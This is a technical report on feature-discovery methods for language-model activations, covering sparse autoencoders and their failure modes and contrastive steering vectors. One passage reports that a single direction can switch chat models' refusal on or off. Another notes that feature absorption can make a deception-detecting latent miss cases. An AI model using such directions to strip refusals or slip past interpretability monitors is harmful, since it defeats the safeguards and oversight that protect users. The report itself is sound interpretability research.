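# Methods for discovering interpretable features in neural network activations: coverage and cost

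## What it means to find a feature in a network's activations

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set by a training procedure. Engineers can read every weight in a language model, and every intermediate number it computes (its activations), and still not know what those numbers stand for. Feature discovery is the branch of interpretability research that looks for parts of the activations that a person can understand, such as a part that tracks whether a text is in French or whether the model is about to refuse a request. Some methods train a second, small network to break the activations into simpler pieces. Others compare the activations from two sets of texts, examine individual units, or train a language model to describe the activations in words. The methods differ in which concepts they find, how much they cost,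 and how far their results can be trusted.

### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns the transformer, the design behind today's language-model assistants. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) uses the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table ..." as an example. The model first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word; suppose there are five, one per word. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in *d*-dimensional space. In a large model, *d* is in the thousands. The model then passes the vector at each token position through a stack of layers.

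A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Neither part overwrites the vector; each computes an update and adds it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step for layer ℓ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

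h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

The running vector h is called the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so its value at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the layers up to that point have added. An activation is the vector the network computes at one layer for one token, either in the residual stream or inside one of the two parts.

At the last token, "table", the model scores candidates for the next word. "Are" should score higher than "is" because the subject is "keys", even though the nearest noun is singular. The vector at this position starts as the embedding of "table", so attention must add information about the noun three positions back. Finding the feature for grammatical number means identifying what differs among the vector's few thousand values when the subject is plural.

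In the MLP, a matrix expands the *d* numbers into a longer list, whose entries are the neurons. A fixed nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, and a second matrix reduces the result to *d* numbers. In the original transformer the nonlinear function was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a neuron is either inactive or active to some degree.

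*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the Anthropic paper from which much of the field's vocabulary comes, uses the term "privileged basis" for a set of axes that the architecture singles out. MLP neurons have a privileged basis because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which gives training some incentive to line a property up with a single neuron. The residual stream doesn't have one. If one rotated the whole space and undid the rotation in the weights that read from it, the model would behave identically even though every individual number in the stream had changed. There is therefore no reason to expect a single entry of the residual stream to mean anything by itself, though a single MLP neuron might.

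### Why one neuron can respond to unrelated things

A neuron often doesn't correspond to a single concept, or does so only roughly. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron in a small language model that became active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

A neuron can become polysemantic, responding to more than one property, in at least three ways. First, it can be an accident of the coordinate system, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows with two neurons and two properties. If each property starts on its own neuron's axis and both are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both properties, but the properties remain perpendicular and no information is lost. Second, training can produce mixed neurons even when there are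 neurons to spare. The third explanation is superposition, in which the network has more properties to store than neurons, so properties must share them. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model. The finding in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is one reason to doubt that neurons are as mixed as superposition implies.

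### Directions, and more of them than dimensions

Most methods give up on the single neuron and look for directions instead. The assumption behind this is the linear representation hypothesis: a concept corresponds to a direction φ in activation space, the projection of h onto φ measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ to h pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. In its strong form the hypothesis covers everything, so that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions,

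h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + ...

while the weak form covers only some concepts. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak form, in the success of simple classifiers and of steering along single directions, and substantial evidence against the strong one. Days of the week are the standard counterexample. Engels and colleagues found them arranged in a circle within a two-dimensional plane, and swapping the contents of that plane changed the model's answers. The reading is contested, since correlated one-dimensional features squeezed into a layer could also form a circle. If it is right, though, a method that returns one direction at a time will return the circle in pieces.

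The second hypothesis, superposition, is that networks store more features than they have dimensions. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, so any extra features must have directions at angles slightly off 90 degrees from the others.

A space of *d* dimensions has only *d* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones it can hold grows exponentially with *d*. The cosine of the angle between two vectors of length one is a sum of *d* products, one for each coordinate. If the vectors point in random directions, the products are positive about as often as negative and mostly cancel, so the cosine is typically about 1/√d in size. In 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, which is less than one degree from perpendicular. The chance that the cosine exceeds ε in size is at most 2e^(−ε²d/2). Among *m* random vectors there are fewer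 than m²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that exceed ε stays below one until *m* reaches e^(ε²d/4). With 4,096 dimensions and ε = 0.1, which keeps every pair within six degrees of perpendicular, this gives about 28,000 directions. With ε = 0.2, or about twelve degrees, it gives more than 10¹⁷. These are lower bounds, because directions chosen at random are not packed as efficiently as possible.

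A network needs to be able to recover individual features from its activations, as well as have room to represent them. Levine uses the example of five features represented as directions in a plane, arranged as a regular pentagon with 72 degrees between neighbours. If two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, projecting their sum onto either one's direction gives 1.31 instead of 1. The extra 0.31 is interference, which does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once.

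Elhage and colleagues observed this trade-off in a tiny network trained to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and reconstruct them with a ReLU. They varied how often each feature was present. When features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

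Shi and colleagues store two on-or-off features in one number, h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, with an error only when both are on. If each feature is on one time in a hundred, this method recovers 99 percent of each feature's variance. The best linear readout recovers at most 50 percent, however rare the features are. A concept can therefore be present in the activations even when a linear classifier scores poorly on it.

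Superposition has been demonstrated in toy networks but remains a hypothesis for language models. Methods that assume superposition can return interpretable features even where there is none, so finding such features does not confirm the hypothesis.

### What the researcher has to supply

A network's weights come without a list of its feature directions, so researchers have to search for them. The search methods can be grouped by what the researcher supplies.

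A supervised method needs labels. For example, a researcher collects thousands of sentence openings, labels each subject as singular or plural, records the activation at the last token and fits a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label. The probe is usually a direction and a threshold. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

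A contrastive method needs examples that differ mainly in the concept of interest. For grammatical number, it runs many pairs such as "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table" through the model, then subtracts the average activation for the singular prompts from the average for the plural ones to get a direction. If adding this direction at the last token makes "are" more likely relative to "is", it works as a steering vector, a direction that changes the model's behaviour. In several publicly released chat models, Arditi and colleagues found a direction that predicts whether the model will refuse, and adding or subtracting it turns refusal on or off.

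An unsupervised method needs only activations, usually from a large amount of text, without any concept named in advance. The main example is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large set, called its dictionary. Each learned unit is called a latent. A person or another model then names each latent by looking at the texts that activate it and guessing what they share. Many papers, including *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), call these units "features", which assumes that each one matches something the network represents. That assumption may be wrong, and the word "latent" avoids it.

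Studying neurons directly also starts without a named concept, but the candidate directions are the network's own axes. Models trained to describe activations in words fit this division less well, because they learn from examples but can produce descriptions that nobody listed beforehand. "Unsupervised feature discovery", a common name for the whole field, leaves out much of it. For example, many steering vectors come from contrastive pairs, for which the researcher chooses the concept, as with labels. Such methods can find only concepts that a researcher thinks to look for, such as deception.

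### Four yardsticks, and the list nobody has

This report compares methods by their coverage and cost. A method's coverage is the share of the concepts represented in a network for which it finds a usable feature. Its cost includes the text, labels and computing time it requires, and the hours people spend reading its output.

Reliability is how far a reported feature can be trusted. Its description may not hold on new text, a second training run may not find it again, or its direction may only be correlated with something else that the network uses. To test for that last problem, a researcher replaces the activation's component along the direction with its value from a different input and checks whether the network's behaviour changes. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The lowest is that a decoder can read a property from the activations, and the highest is an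 account of the computation that predicts behaviour beyond the data it was based on.

The last criterion is fitness for a purpose, meaning whether the output helps with a particular job more than the alternatives would. This has to be measured separately. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, stresses that a feature can be useful for controlling a model even when its explanation is wrong.

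Coverage is hard to measure because it is a share of a total, and there is no list of the features a language model really has, nor an agreed definition that would generate one. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes anything a network has discovered and people have not. They leaned towards the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, but admitted that it is slightly circular.

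Counting the features a method finds is also hard, because latents can overlap or duplicate one another. "Gemma Scope", which introduced a public collection of SAEs, warns that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They had no gold-standard measure of a dictionary's quality, so they used the training loss as a proxy.

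So researchers measure coverage where they can list the true features themselves, for example in artificial data. In an experiment that Shi and colleagues review, Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, generated artificial activations from them and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents. Two common designs captured about 67 percent of the variance in the activations, yet only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in the dictionary. A different design recovered 99.9 percent of them. Good reconstruction is a poor guide to coverage. The designs may rank differently on a real network, because real features are correlated and these were not.

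Board games are closer to a real case. Karvonen and colleagues used a transformer trained on transcripts of chess games, where the board state after every move is known exactly, and scored how well individual latents classified a list of board properties. The best dictionaries scored 0.48 out of 1. Linear probes on the same activations scored 0.98, so the activations contained nearly all of the information, but the dictionaries failed to isolate much of it in single latents. Dictionaries trained on an untrained copy of the network scored 0.11, which suggests that most of the 0.48 reflects something the network had learned.

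Even here, researchers choose the list of concepts. The list can leave out things the network represents and include things it represents badly. Probes did less well on 6 of 15 chess strategy concepts, and the dictionaries did worst on the same concepts. A failed search is even harder to interpret in a language model. The concept may be absent from that layer, or it may not be represented as a single direction. The training text may also have contained too few examples of the concept, or the dictionary may have had no latent available for it.

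## How sparse autoencoders learn a dictionary

To train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers run text through a language model, record its activations at one place, and fit the SAE to them. The language model's weights do not change. After training, researchers label the SAE's latents.

### Collecting the activations

Before training an SAE, researchers must choose a layer and, within it, the residual stream, the attention output or some part of the MLP. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream halfway through the model. It has fewer dimensions than the MLP has neurons, so training takes less compute, and they expected the middle of the model to hold abstract features. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on activations from five sixths of the way through OpenAI's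 GPT-4. They wanted a layer that had many features but was not yet specialised for predicting the next token.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) describe a run of fairly ordinary size in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They passed 500 million tokens of web text through Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and recorded the residual stream at layer 12 of 26, which gave a vector of 2,304 numbers for each token. Their SAE had 73,728 latents, or 32 for every dimension of that vector. The encoder and decoder each need one weight per latent per dimension, so this SAE has about 340 million weights for a single layer.

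Before training, researchers shuffle the activations so that each batch mixes tokens from different texts, since neighbouring tokens tend to have related activations. They also normalise the activations, because their size differs from model to model and the same sparsity setting would otherwise be stricter for some models than for others. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of informal notes from Anthropic's interpretability team, multiply the whole dataset by one constant so that the average activation has length √n in n dimensions. Gao and colleagues instead rescale every activation to length one, which discards any information in its length.

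### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder computes a strength for every latent. For an activation h, the strength of latent i in the basic design is

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the latent's encoder direction, and the product wᵢ · h is large when h points that way. The bias bᵢ shifts the product up or down. If bᵢ is negative, the latent is active only when the product exceeds |bᵢ|, because ReLU sets negative values to zero.

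The decoder then adds up the dictionary's directions, each multiplied by its latent's strength:

ĥ = c + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + ... + fₘvₘ

The vector c is the same for every token, and vᵢ is the direction that latent i contributes. A latent therefore has two directions, one for detecting a feature and one for rebuilding it, and they can differ. Most terms in the sum are zero. In Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, fewer than 300 of the 34 million latents were active per token on average.

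Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce a loss, averaged over tokens:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁‖v₁‖ + f₂‖v₂‖ + ... + fₘ‖vₘ‖)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. Minimizing it alone would not produce interpretable latents. An SAE with far more latents than dimensions can reconstruct almost any activation if it can use all of its latents at once, so no single latent would need to match a concept. The second term, the sparsity penalty, increases the loss when latents are active, and λ controls by how much.

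An L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' strengths, has a slope that gradient descent can follow. Penalizing the number of active latents, called L0, would be more natural, but that number changes in whole steps, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow.

The penalty multiplies each strength by ‖vᵢ‖, the length of the decoder direction, so that the SAE can't lower the penalty just by rescaling. Without this factor, halving every strength and doubling the length of every decoder direction would halve the penalty but leave the reconstruction and the set of active latents unchanged. Repeating this would make the penalty arbitrarily small without making the SAE any sparser. Earlier SAEs prevented this by fixing every decoder direction at length one, as *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains.

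Each training step takes a batch of activations, encodes and decodes them, computes the loss, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. In Conerly and colleagues' training setup, a batch holds 32,768 activations. The sparsity coefficient λ starts at zero and rises steadily until the end of the run, so reconstruction dominates early and sparsity matters more later.

Researchers usually measure how well an SAE reconstructs activations by explained variance. This is one minus the ratio of the SAE's average squared error to the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than that guess. All three of Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries scored at least 0.65.

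### Shrinkage, and designs that avoid it

The L1 penalty makes active latents too weak. Take an SAE with a single latent whose decoder direction has length one, and suppose the feature is present with a true strength of 2. With λ = 0.4, the loss is

(2 − f)² + 0.4f

Suppose a feature has a true strength of 2, its latent has activation f, and the loss is the squared error plus a sparsity penalty, (2 − f)² + 0.4f. At f = 2 the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is 0.8. At f = 1.8 the squared error is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.72, so the loss falls to 0.76. Training settles at f = 1.8 because the slope of the loss, −2(2 − f) + 0.4, is zero there. For any true strength s and penalty coefficient λ, the activation that minimizes the loss is s − λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. In this simple case, every active latent is therefore 0.2 below its feature's true strength, and a feature with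 a true strength below 0.2 gets an activation of zero.

Researchers call this shrinkage. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) measured it on real activations by calculating how much they would have to stretch an SAE's reconstructions to get the best fit. Reconstructions from ordinary SAEs were too short, and the bias grew as they raised λ to make the latents sparser.

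The Gated SAE addresses shrinkage by separating the encoder's two jobs, which are determining which latents are active and estimating how strong they are. Only the first job needs a sparsity penalty. For each latent, the encoder calculates a gate, which is either 0 or 1, and a magnitude, then multiplies them to get the latent's strength. The penalty applies only to the calculation that sets the gate. This removed the shrinkage, and in typical settings Gated SAEs also needed only about half as many active latents for reconstructions of similar quality.

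Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested a simpler fix on a one-layer model: training an ordinary SAE and correcting its strengths afterwards. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the Gated SAE. The L1 penalty had evidently led the ordinary SAE to learn worse directions as well as weaker strengths. The worse directions are the more serious problem for finding features, because the dictionary is made up of these directions.

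The JumpReLU SAE, from *Jumping Ahead*, gets a similar effect with one extra number per latent, a threshold. If the encoder's result for a latent is above its threshold, the result passes through unchanged; otherwise the latent's strength is zero. In the pentagon of five features in a plane, a latent whose encoder direction matches its own feature's gets 0.31 from interference when only a neighbouring feature is present, at strength 1. An ordinary SAE can remove this false reading with a bias of −0.31, but then the latent reads 0.69 when its own feature is present at strength 1. Stretching the encoder direction could correct that case, but it would give wrong values at other strengths. A threshold of 0.31 removes the interference and leaves the correct reading of 1 unchanged.

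JumpReLU SAEs also replace the L1 penalty with a fixed penalty of λ for each active latent, whatever its strength. This penalty is harder to train with, which is what made L1 attractive. A tiny change in a threshold moves hardly any activations across it, so the loss on a given activation stays the same and provides no slope. But the loss averaged over all possible activations changes smoothly, because some of them always lie close to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope of that average from the activations within a narrow window around the threshold. Training then raises a latent's threshold if activations just above it reduce the squared error by less than λ, and lowers it if they reduce the error by more.

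The TopK SAE from Gao and colleagues keeps the k largest latent activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. This enforces sparsity, so the main loss is just the squared error, with no penalty to cause shrinkage. TopK also lets the researcher set the number of active latents directly, whereas reaching a particular L0 with a penalty takes trial and error over λ.

The drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, regardless of how much its activation contains. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead keep the n × k largest latent values across a batch of n activations. Some activations then used a single latent and others more than 80. Many of the sparsest came from the marker that opens a text, which carries little information. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection so that a token's latents don't depend on the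 other tokens in its batch.

BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both models that Bussmann and colleagues tested. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK also had lower squared error than JumpReLU at every sparsity setting, but JumpReLU's reconstructions worsened next-token prediction less when put back into the language model, except at the sparsest setting.

These four designs mainly improve the accuracy of a reconstruction for a given number of active latents. None has made latents much easier to understand. In a blind comparison, human raters judged Gated SAE latents at least comparable to ordinary ones, but the difference was not conclusive. In the later paper, randomly chosen latents from JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs were about equally interpretable.

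### Latents that never become active

A large dictionary can contain many latents that do nothing. When a latent is inactive, a slight change to its weights usually leaves it inactive, so the reconstruction stays the same and gradient descent does not change those weights. A latent that is inactive on every token can therefore stay inactive for the rest of training, in which case it is called dead.

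Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 percent of latents were dead in their 1-million-latent dictionary, 35 percent in the 4-million one, and 65 percent in the 34-million one, which left the largest with only about 12 million working latents. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of latents were dead when they took no steps to prevent it.

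Two changes brought the share of dead latents down to 7 percent in a dictionary of 16 million. The first was to start training with each latent's encoder direction equal to its decoder direction, so that the latent initially responded to the same direction it would help to reconstruct. The second was an auxiliary loss, which trains the dead latents with the highest encoder outputs, usually 512 of them, to reconstruct the part of each activation that the active latents missed. This gives those dead latents a gradient towards something the rest of the dictionary doesn't capture.

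Conerly and colleagues instead apply a small penalty to inactive latents, which gives them a gradient too. They also set the initial biases so that roughly 10,000 latents are active on each activation when training starts. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still applies a version of the auxiliary loss to units that have been inactive for 100 training steps on one model and 1,000 on another. Because the test for deadness varies this much, percentages of dead latents from different papers are hard to compare.

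### Splitting

Dead latents waste capacity but are easy to detect. Faults among active latents can mislead a reader because each latent may look sensible by itself.

One such fault, feature splitting, appears when researchers train dictionaries of different sizes on the same model. Templeton and colleagues found a single "San Francisco" latent in their dictionary of one million latents. Their dictionary of four million had two latents for the same subject, and their dictionary of 34 million had eleven, each more specific. Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L", and noted that some purposes call for both latents and others for a single one.

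A larger dictionary can lose a general concept that a smaller one represents. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of punctuation. A small dictionary might have one latent for all punctuation marks, while a larger one has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general. This is a problem because the language model may well use the general category. The loss results from the sparsity requirement, since representing a comma with a "punctuation" latent and a "comma" latent takes two active latents, while a single "comma" latent whose direction includes the punctuation direction can represent it alone.

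Training for sparsity can also combine unrelated concepts into one latent. If colour and shape vary independently, a single "red triangle" latent represents a red triangle with fewer active latents than separate "red" and "triangle" latents do, but a dictionary built this way needs an entry for every combination of colour and shape.

Much of a larger dictionary can come from splitting features. Leask and others, cited by Bussmann and colleagues, doubled the size of a dictionary and found that only a third of the latents in the larger one represented anything new.

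### Absorption

In feature absorption, the general latent remains but has exceptions that its label doesn't indicate. Chanin and colleagues studied this with spelling, where the right answer is always known. They trained linear probes to read the first letter of a word from Gemma-2-2B's activations, then looked for latents in the public Gemma Scope dictionaries that also detected the first letter.

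One latent at layer 3 seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision (the share of a detector's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases that it catches). Yet the latent was inactive on "short", which the probe classified correctly and the model could spell. A different latent, which was active on variants of "short", was active instead.

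The "short" latent encoded the missing first-letter information. Its component along the probe's "starts with S" direction was about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the latent was about five times as strong on "short", so it contributed a similar amount. When Chanin and colleagues switched the latent off, the model favoured the correct letter much less. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, switching it off had no significant effect, so the model was using that component to spell the word.

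Training leads to this because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and q the direction for "short", both of length one and perpendicular to each other. Whenever "short" appears, both features are present, and the activation is p + q. With one latent for each feature, both at strength 1, the sparsity penalty is 2λ. If the "short" latent instead takes the direction of p + q, which has length √2, it can rebuild the activation alone for a penalty of about 1.41λ. A penalty that counts active latents falls further, from 2λ to λ, and in a TopK SAE the change frees a place for another latent. But the "starts with S" latent must then stay inactive on "short", or the reconstruction would contain p twice, so this exception is part of the optimal solution.

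Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause of absorption in artificial data with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them perfectly. When the researchers made one feature occur only together with another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two. Absorption therefore arises even when every true feature is a clean direction and the dictionary has one latent per feature. It requires only a hierarchy in which one concept always implies another, and such hierarchies are common in language.

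They found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. They measured the absorption rate, which is the share of words the probe gets right where the letter's own latents are all inactive and another latent carries the letter instead. This rate probably undercounts absorption because it ignores cases where the main latent is only weakened or where several latents carry the letter together. The first-letter task has since become a common test for new designs, including *Tree SAE* (2026), which builds a hierarchy into the dictionary.

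Absorption matters most when people use a latent to detect a problem such as deception. A latent with unpredictable exceptions could look reliable in every example a researcher checks and still miss other cases.

### Nested dictionaries

The Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, is designed to reduce both splitting and absorption. Bussmann and colleagues put the latents in a fixed order and train the SAE to reconstruct each activation from several groups of latents, each containing the one before. In their experiment on Gemma-2-2B, the five groups were the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents, and all 65,536. The loss adds up the squared errors of all five reconstructions.

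Suppose a latent for female names is among the first 2,048 and a latent for the name "Lily" is number 40,000. If the female-name latent were inactive on "Lily", the first four of the five reconstructions would lack the female-name direction, because none of them can use the "Lily" latent. Their errors would therefore increase. This added error protects against absorption between latents in different groups, but does nothing to stop it between two latents that are both in the first group.

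In a small model trained on children's stories, a dictionary of 300 latents had one that was active on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was not active on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and a general one that was active on female names including "Lily".

On Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 latents active per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE used an average of one latent to represent each initial letter, while BatchTopK used three. However, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70 percent of the variance, compared with 72 percent for BatchTopK. Some loss is expected because absorption helps an SAE reconstruct activations efficiently. Choosing between the two designs by reconstruction alone would favor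 BatchTopK, even though its absorption rate is roughly ten times as high. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee that the same useful latents will reappear in a second training run.

### Changing what the latents reconstruct

All the designs so far reconstruct their input activation. A transcoder has the same encoder, decoder and sparsity requirement but a different target: it typically learns to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Each latent then links a pattern in the MLP's input to a direction in its output, so the dictionary describes a step of the computation rather than the contents of one activation. Conerly and colleagues write their training recipe for the general case, where the target can differ from the input, and treat an SAE as the special case where the two are the same.

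End-to-end SAEs change the training target in another way. The usual squared error weights errors in all directions equally, although the language model may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with good reconstructions from their dictionary of 16 million latents, its predictions became only about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

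Braun and colleagues proposed the end-to-end SAE, which is trained directly on this effect. Training puts the SAE's reconstruction back into the frozen model, runs the remaining layers, and adjusts the SAE to bring the next-token probabilities closer to the original ones. This should favour latents that affect the model's behaviour, but it does little to encourage latents for properties that the model represents without using them for the current prediction.

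### Writing and scoring labels

After training, a latent is a number with two directions attached. The standard way to label thousands of them is automated interpretability, which researchers at OpenAI first applied to neurons. The researcher first records where a latent is active, and how strongly, across a large sample of text. A language model then receives some of the passages with the active tokens marked and writes a short description of what they have in common. To test the description, the researcher gives it to a model along with new passages, without the activations, and the model predicts where the latent will be active. The score measures how well these predictions match the actual activations.

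Bussmann and colleagues scored 1,000 latents this way, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus to write the descriptions and make the predictions for 100 random latents and 100 random neurons. The latents scored significantly higher.

A description's score depends on which mistakes the scoring method counts. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored highly because it covered every case in which the unit was active, and the score gave little weight to the other uses of "stop" that it wrongly included. Such errors become more serious in large dictionaries, where latents are more specific.

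Templeton and colleagues also checked whether latents activate on text that doesn't fit their descriptions. They had Claude 3 Opus grade how well a latent's description matched the passages that activated it, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (cleanly identifies the activating text). For the four latents they examined closely, strong activations fitted the descriptions very well and weak ones less so, which means a label based on the strongest examples describes only part of what a latent does. For example, the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent was weakly active for other landmarks in San Francisco.

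Grading active passages cannot reveal where the latent should have been active but wasn't. The "starts with S" latent could get top marks and still fail to activate on "short". Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to measure such omissions at scale, since this would take an unbiased supply of texts about each concept. Standard label scores also appear not to detect the problem, since Matryoshka and BatchTopK latents scored about the same in Bussmann and colleagues' test despite the large difference in absorption. A high score also doesn't show that training found real features, because Korznikov and colleagues got 0.87 from SAEs with partly random weights, compared with 0.90 from fully trained ones.

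Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend treating a label as a hypothesis and testing it on hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the concept but aren't examples of it. Templeton and colleagues did this by hand for a latent that was active on a misspelled variable name in a Python program. The latent was inactive on the same misspelling in an English sentence, which ruled out the label "typo". It was also active on a division by zero, so "typo in code" was too narrow. They settled on "errors in code" and then tested that label by changing the latent's strength inside the model. Forcing the latent far above its normal range made Claude 3 Sonnet produce an error message for a correct program. When they forced it strongly negative, the model gave a program with a real bug the output it would have produced without the bug.

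## How steering vectors are extracted, with and without labelled examples

Researchers extract most steering vectors by first naming a behaviour and then contrasting examples of it, whereas they name an SAE's latents only after training. A smaller group of methods searches for steering vectors without a behaviour chosen in advance.

### Subtracting two averages

The most widely tested method is Contrastive Activation Addition, which Rimsky and colleagues published in 2024. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) applies it to Llama 2-7B-Chat, an older open model from Meta with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. One of the behaviours tested is short-sightedness, with a question that offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, as options A and B. The researcher makes two copies of the prompt, ends one with the letter of the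 impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient one, and runs both through the model. For each copy, the researcher records the residual stream at the final letter, in this case after layer 13.

The two copies are identical up to the letter, so subtracting one activation from the other removes much of what they share, such as the topic. The difference between the letters A and B remains, and would swamp the vector if the impatient answer were always B. Researchers therefore randomise which letter goes with which answer, and average over many questions. With n pairs, the steering vector is

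s = (1/n) × [(a₁⁺ − a₁⁻) + (a₂⁺ − a₂⁻) + ... + (aₙ⁺ − aₙ⁻)]

where aᵢ⁺ is the activation for the answer that shows the behaviour in pair i, and aᵢ⁻ the activation for the other answer. The average of the differences equals the difference between the two averages, so shuffling the pairs would leave s unchanged. To steer, the researcher replaces the activation h at the same layer with

h + λs

A larger λ pushes harder, and a negative λ pushes away from the behaviour.

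In a two-dimensional example with three pairs, the activations that show the behaviour are (3, 2), (5, 1) and (4, 3), which average (4, 2). The activations that don't show it are (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2), which average (1, 1). The steering vector is the difference between the averages, (3, 1). At λ = 1, it moves a new activation at (1, 2) to (4, 3). The same shift moves the negative average exactly onto the positive one, and λ = 2 would move it well past that point.

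Using a steering vector also requires choosing a layer and a strength. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tried every layer of two chat models on held-out questions. The best layer was nearly the same for many behaviours, so they used layer 13 for Llama 2-7B-Chat and layer 21 for Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Large multipliers make the model's text less fluent, which limits how strongly the vector can be applied.

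A researcher can also fit the vector by gradient descent, which needs examples of the target behaviour but none of its opposite. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) starts the vector at zero and trains it on 50 questions with desired answers, so that the model becomes more likely to give those answers. A cap on the vector's length limits how much it changes the model's activations.

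### Who writes the examples

Activation Addition (Turner et al., 2023) computes a steering vector by subtracting the model's activations on one prompt from its activations on another. The vector therefore also captures unintended differences between the two prompts, such as their length or a particular word. Contrastive Activation Addition averages over a whole dataset, so accidental differences tend to cancel while the intended one remains, but someone has to write the dataset. Tan et al. and Braun both used a public collection in which a language model had written 1,000 questions for each behaviour.

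Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, require the researcher only to describe a trait. A language model writes contrasting prompts from that description, and the vector is again a difference of averages. *VSPO* (2026), a method for training models to behave in a particular way, instead uses edited answers. The model under study answers a set of prompts, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewrites each answer twice, once towards the property and once away from it. Since both versions come from the same answer, they should differ in little else.

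Automation makes steering vectors easier to produce, but they can still pick up unintended features. If the model that writes the examples tends to make flattering answers longer than blunt ones, a flattery vector will also partly encode length, and averaging over more pairs won't remove that.

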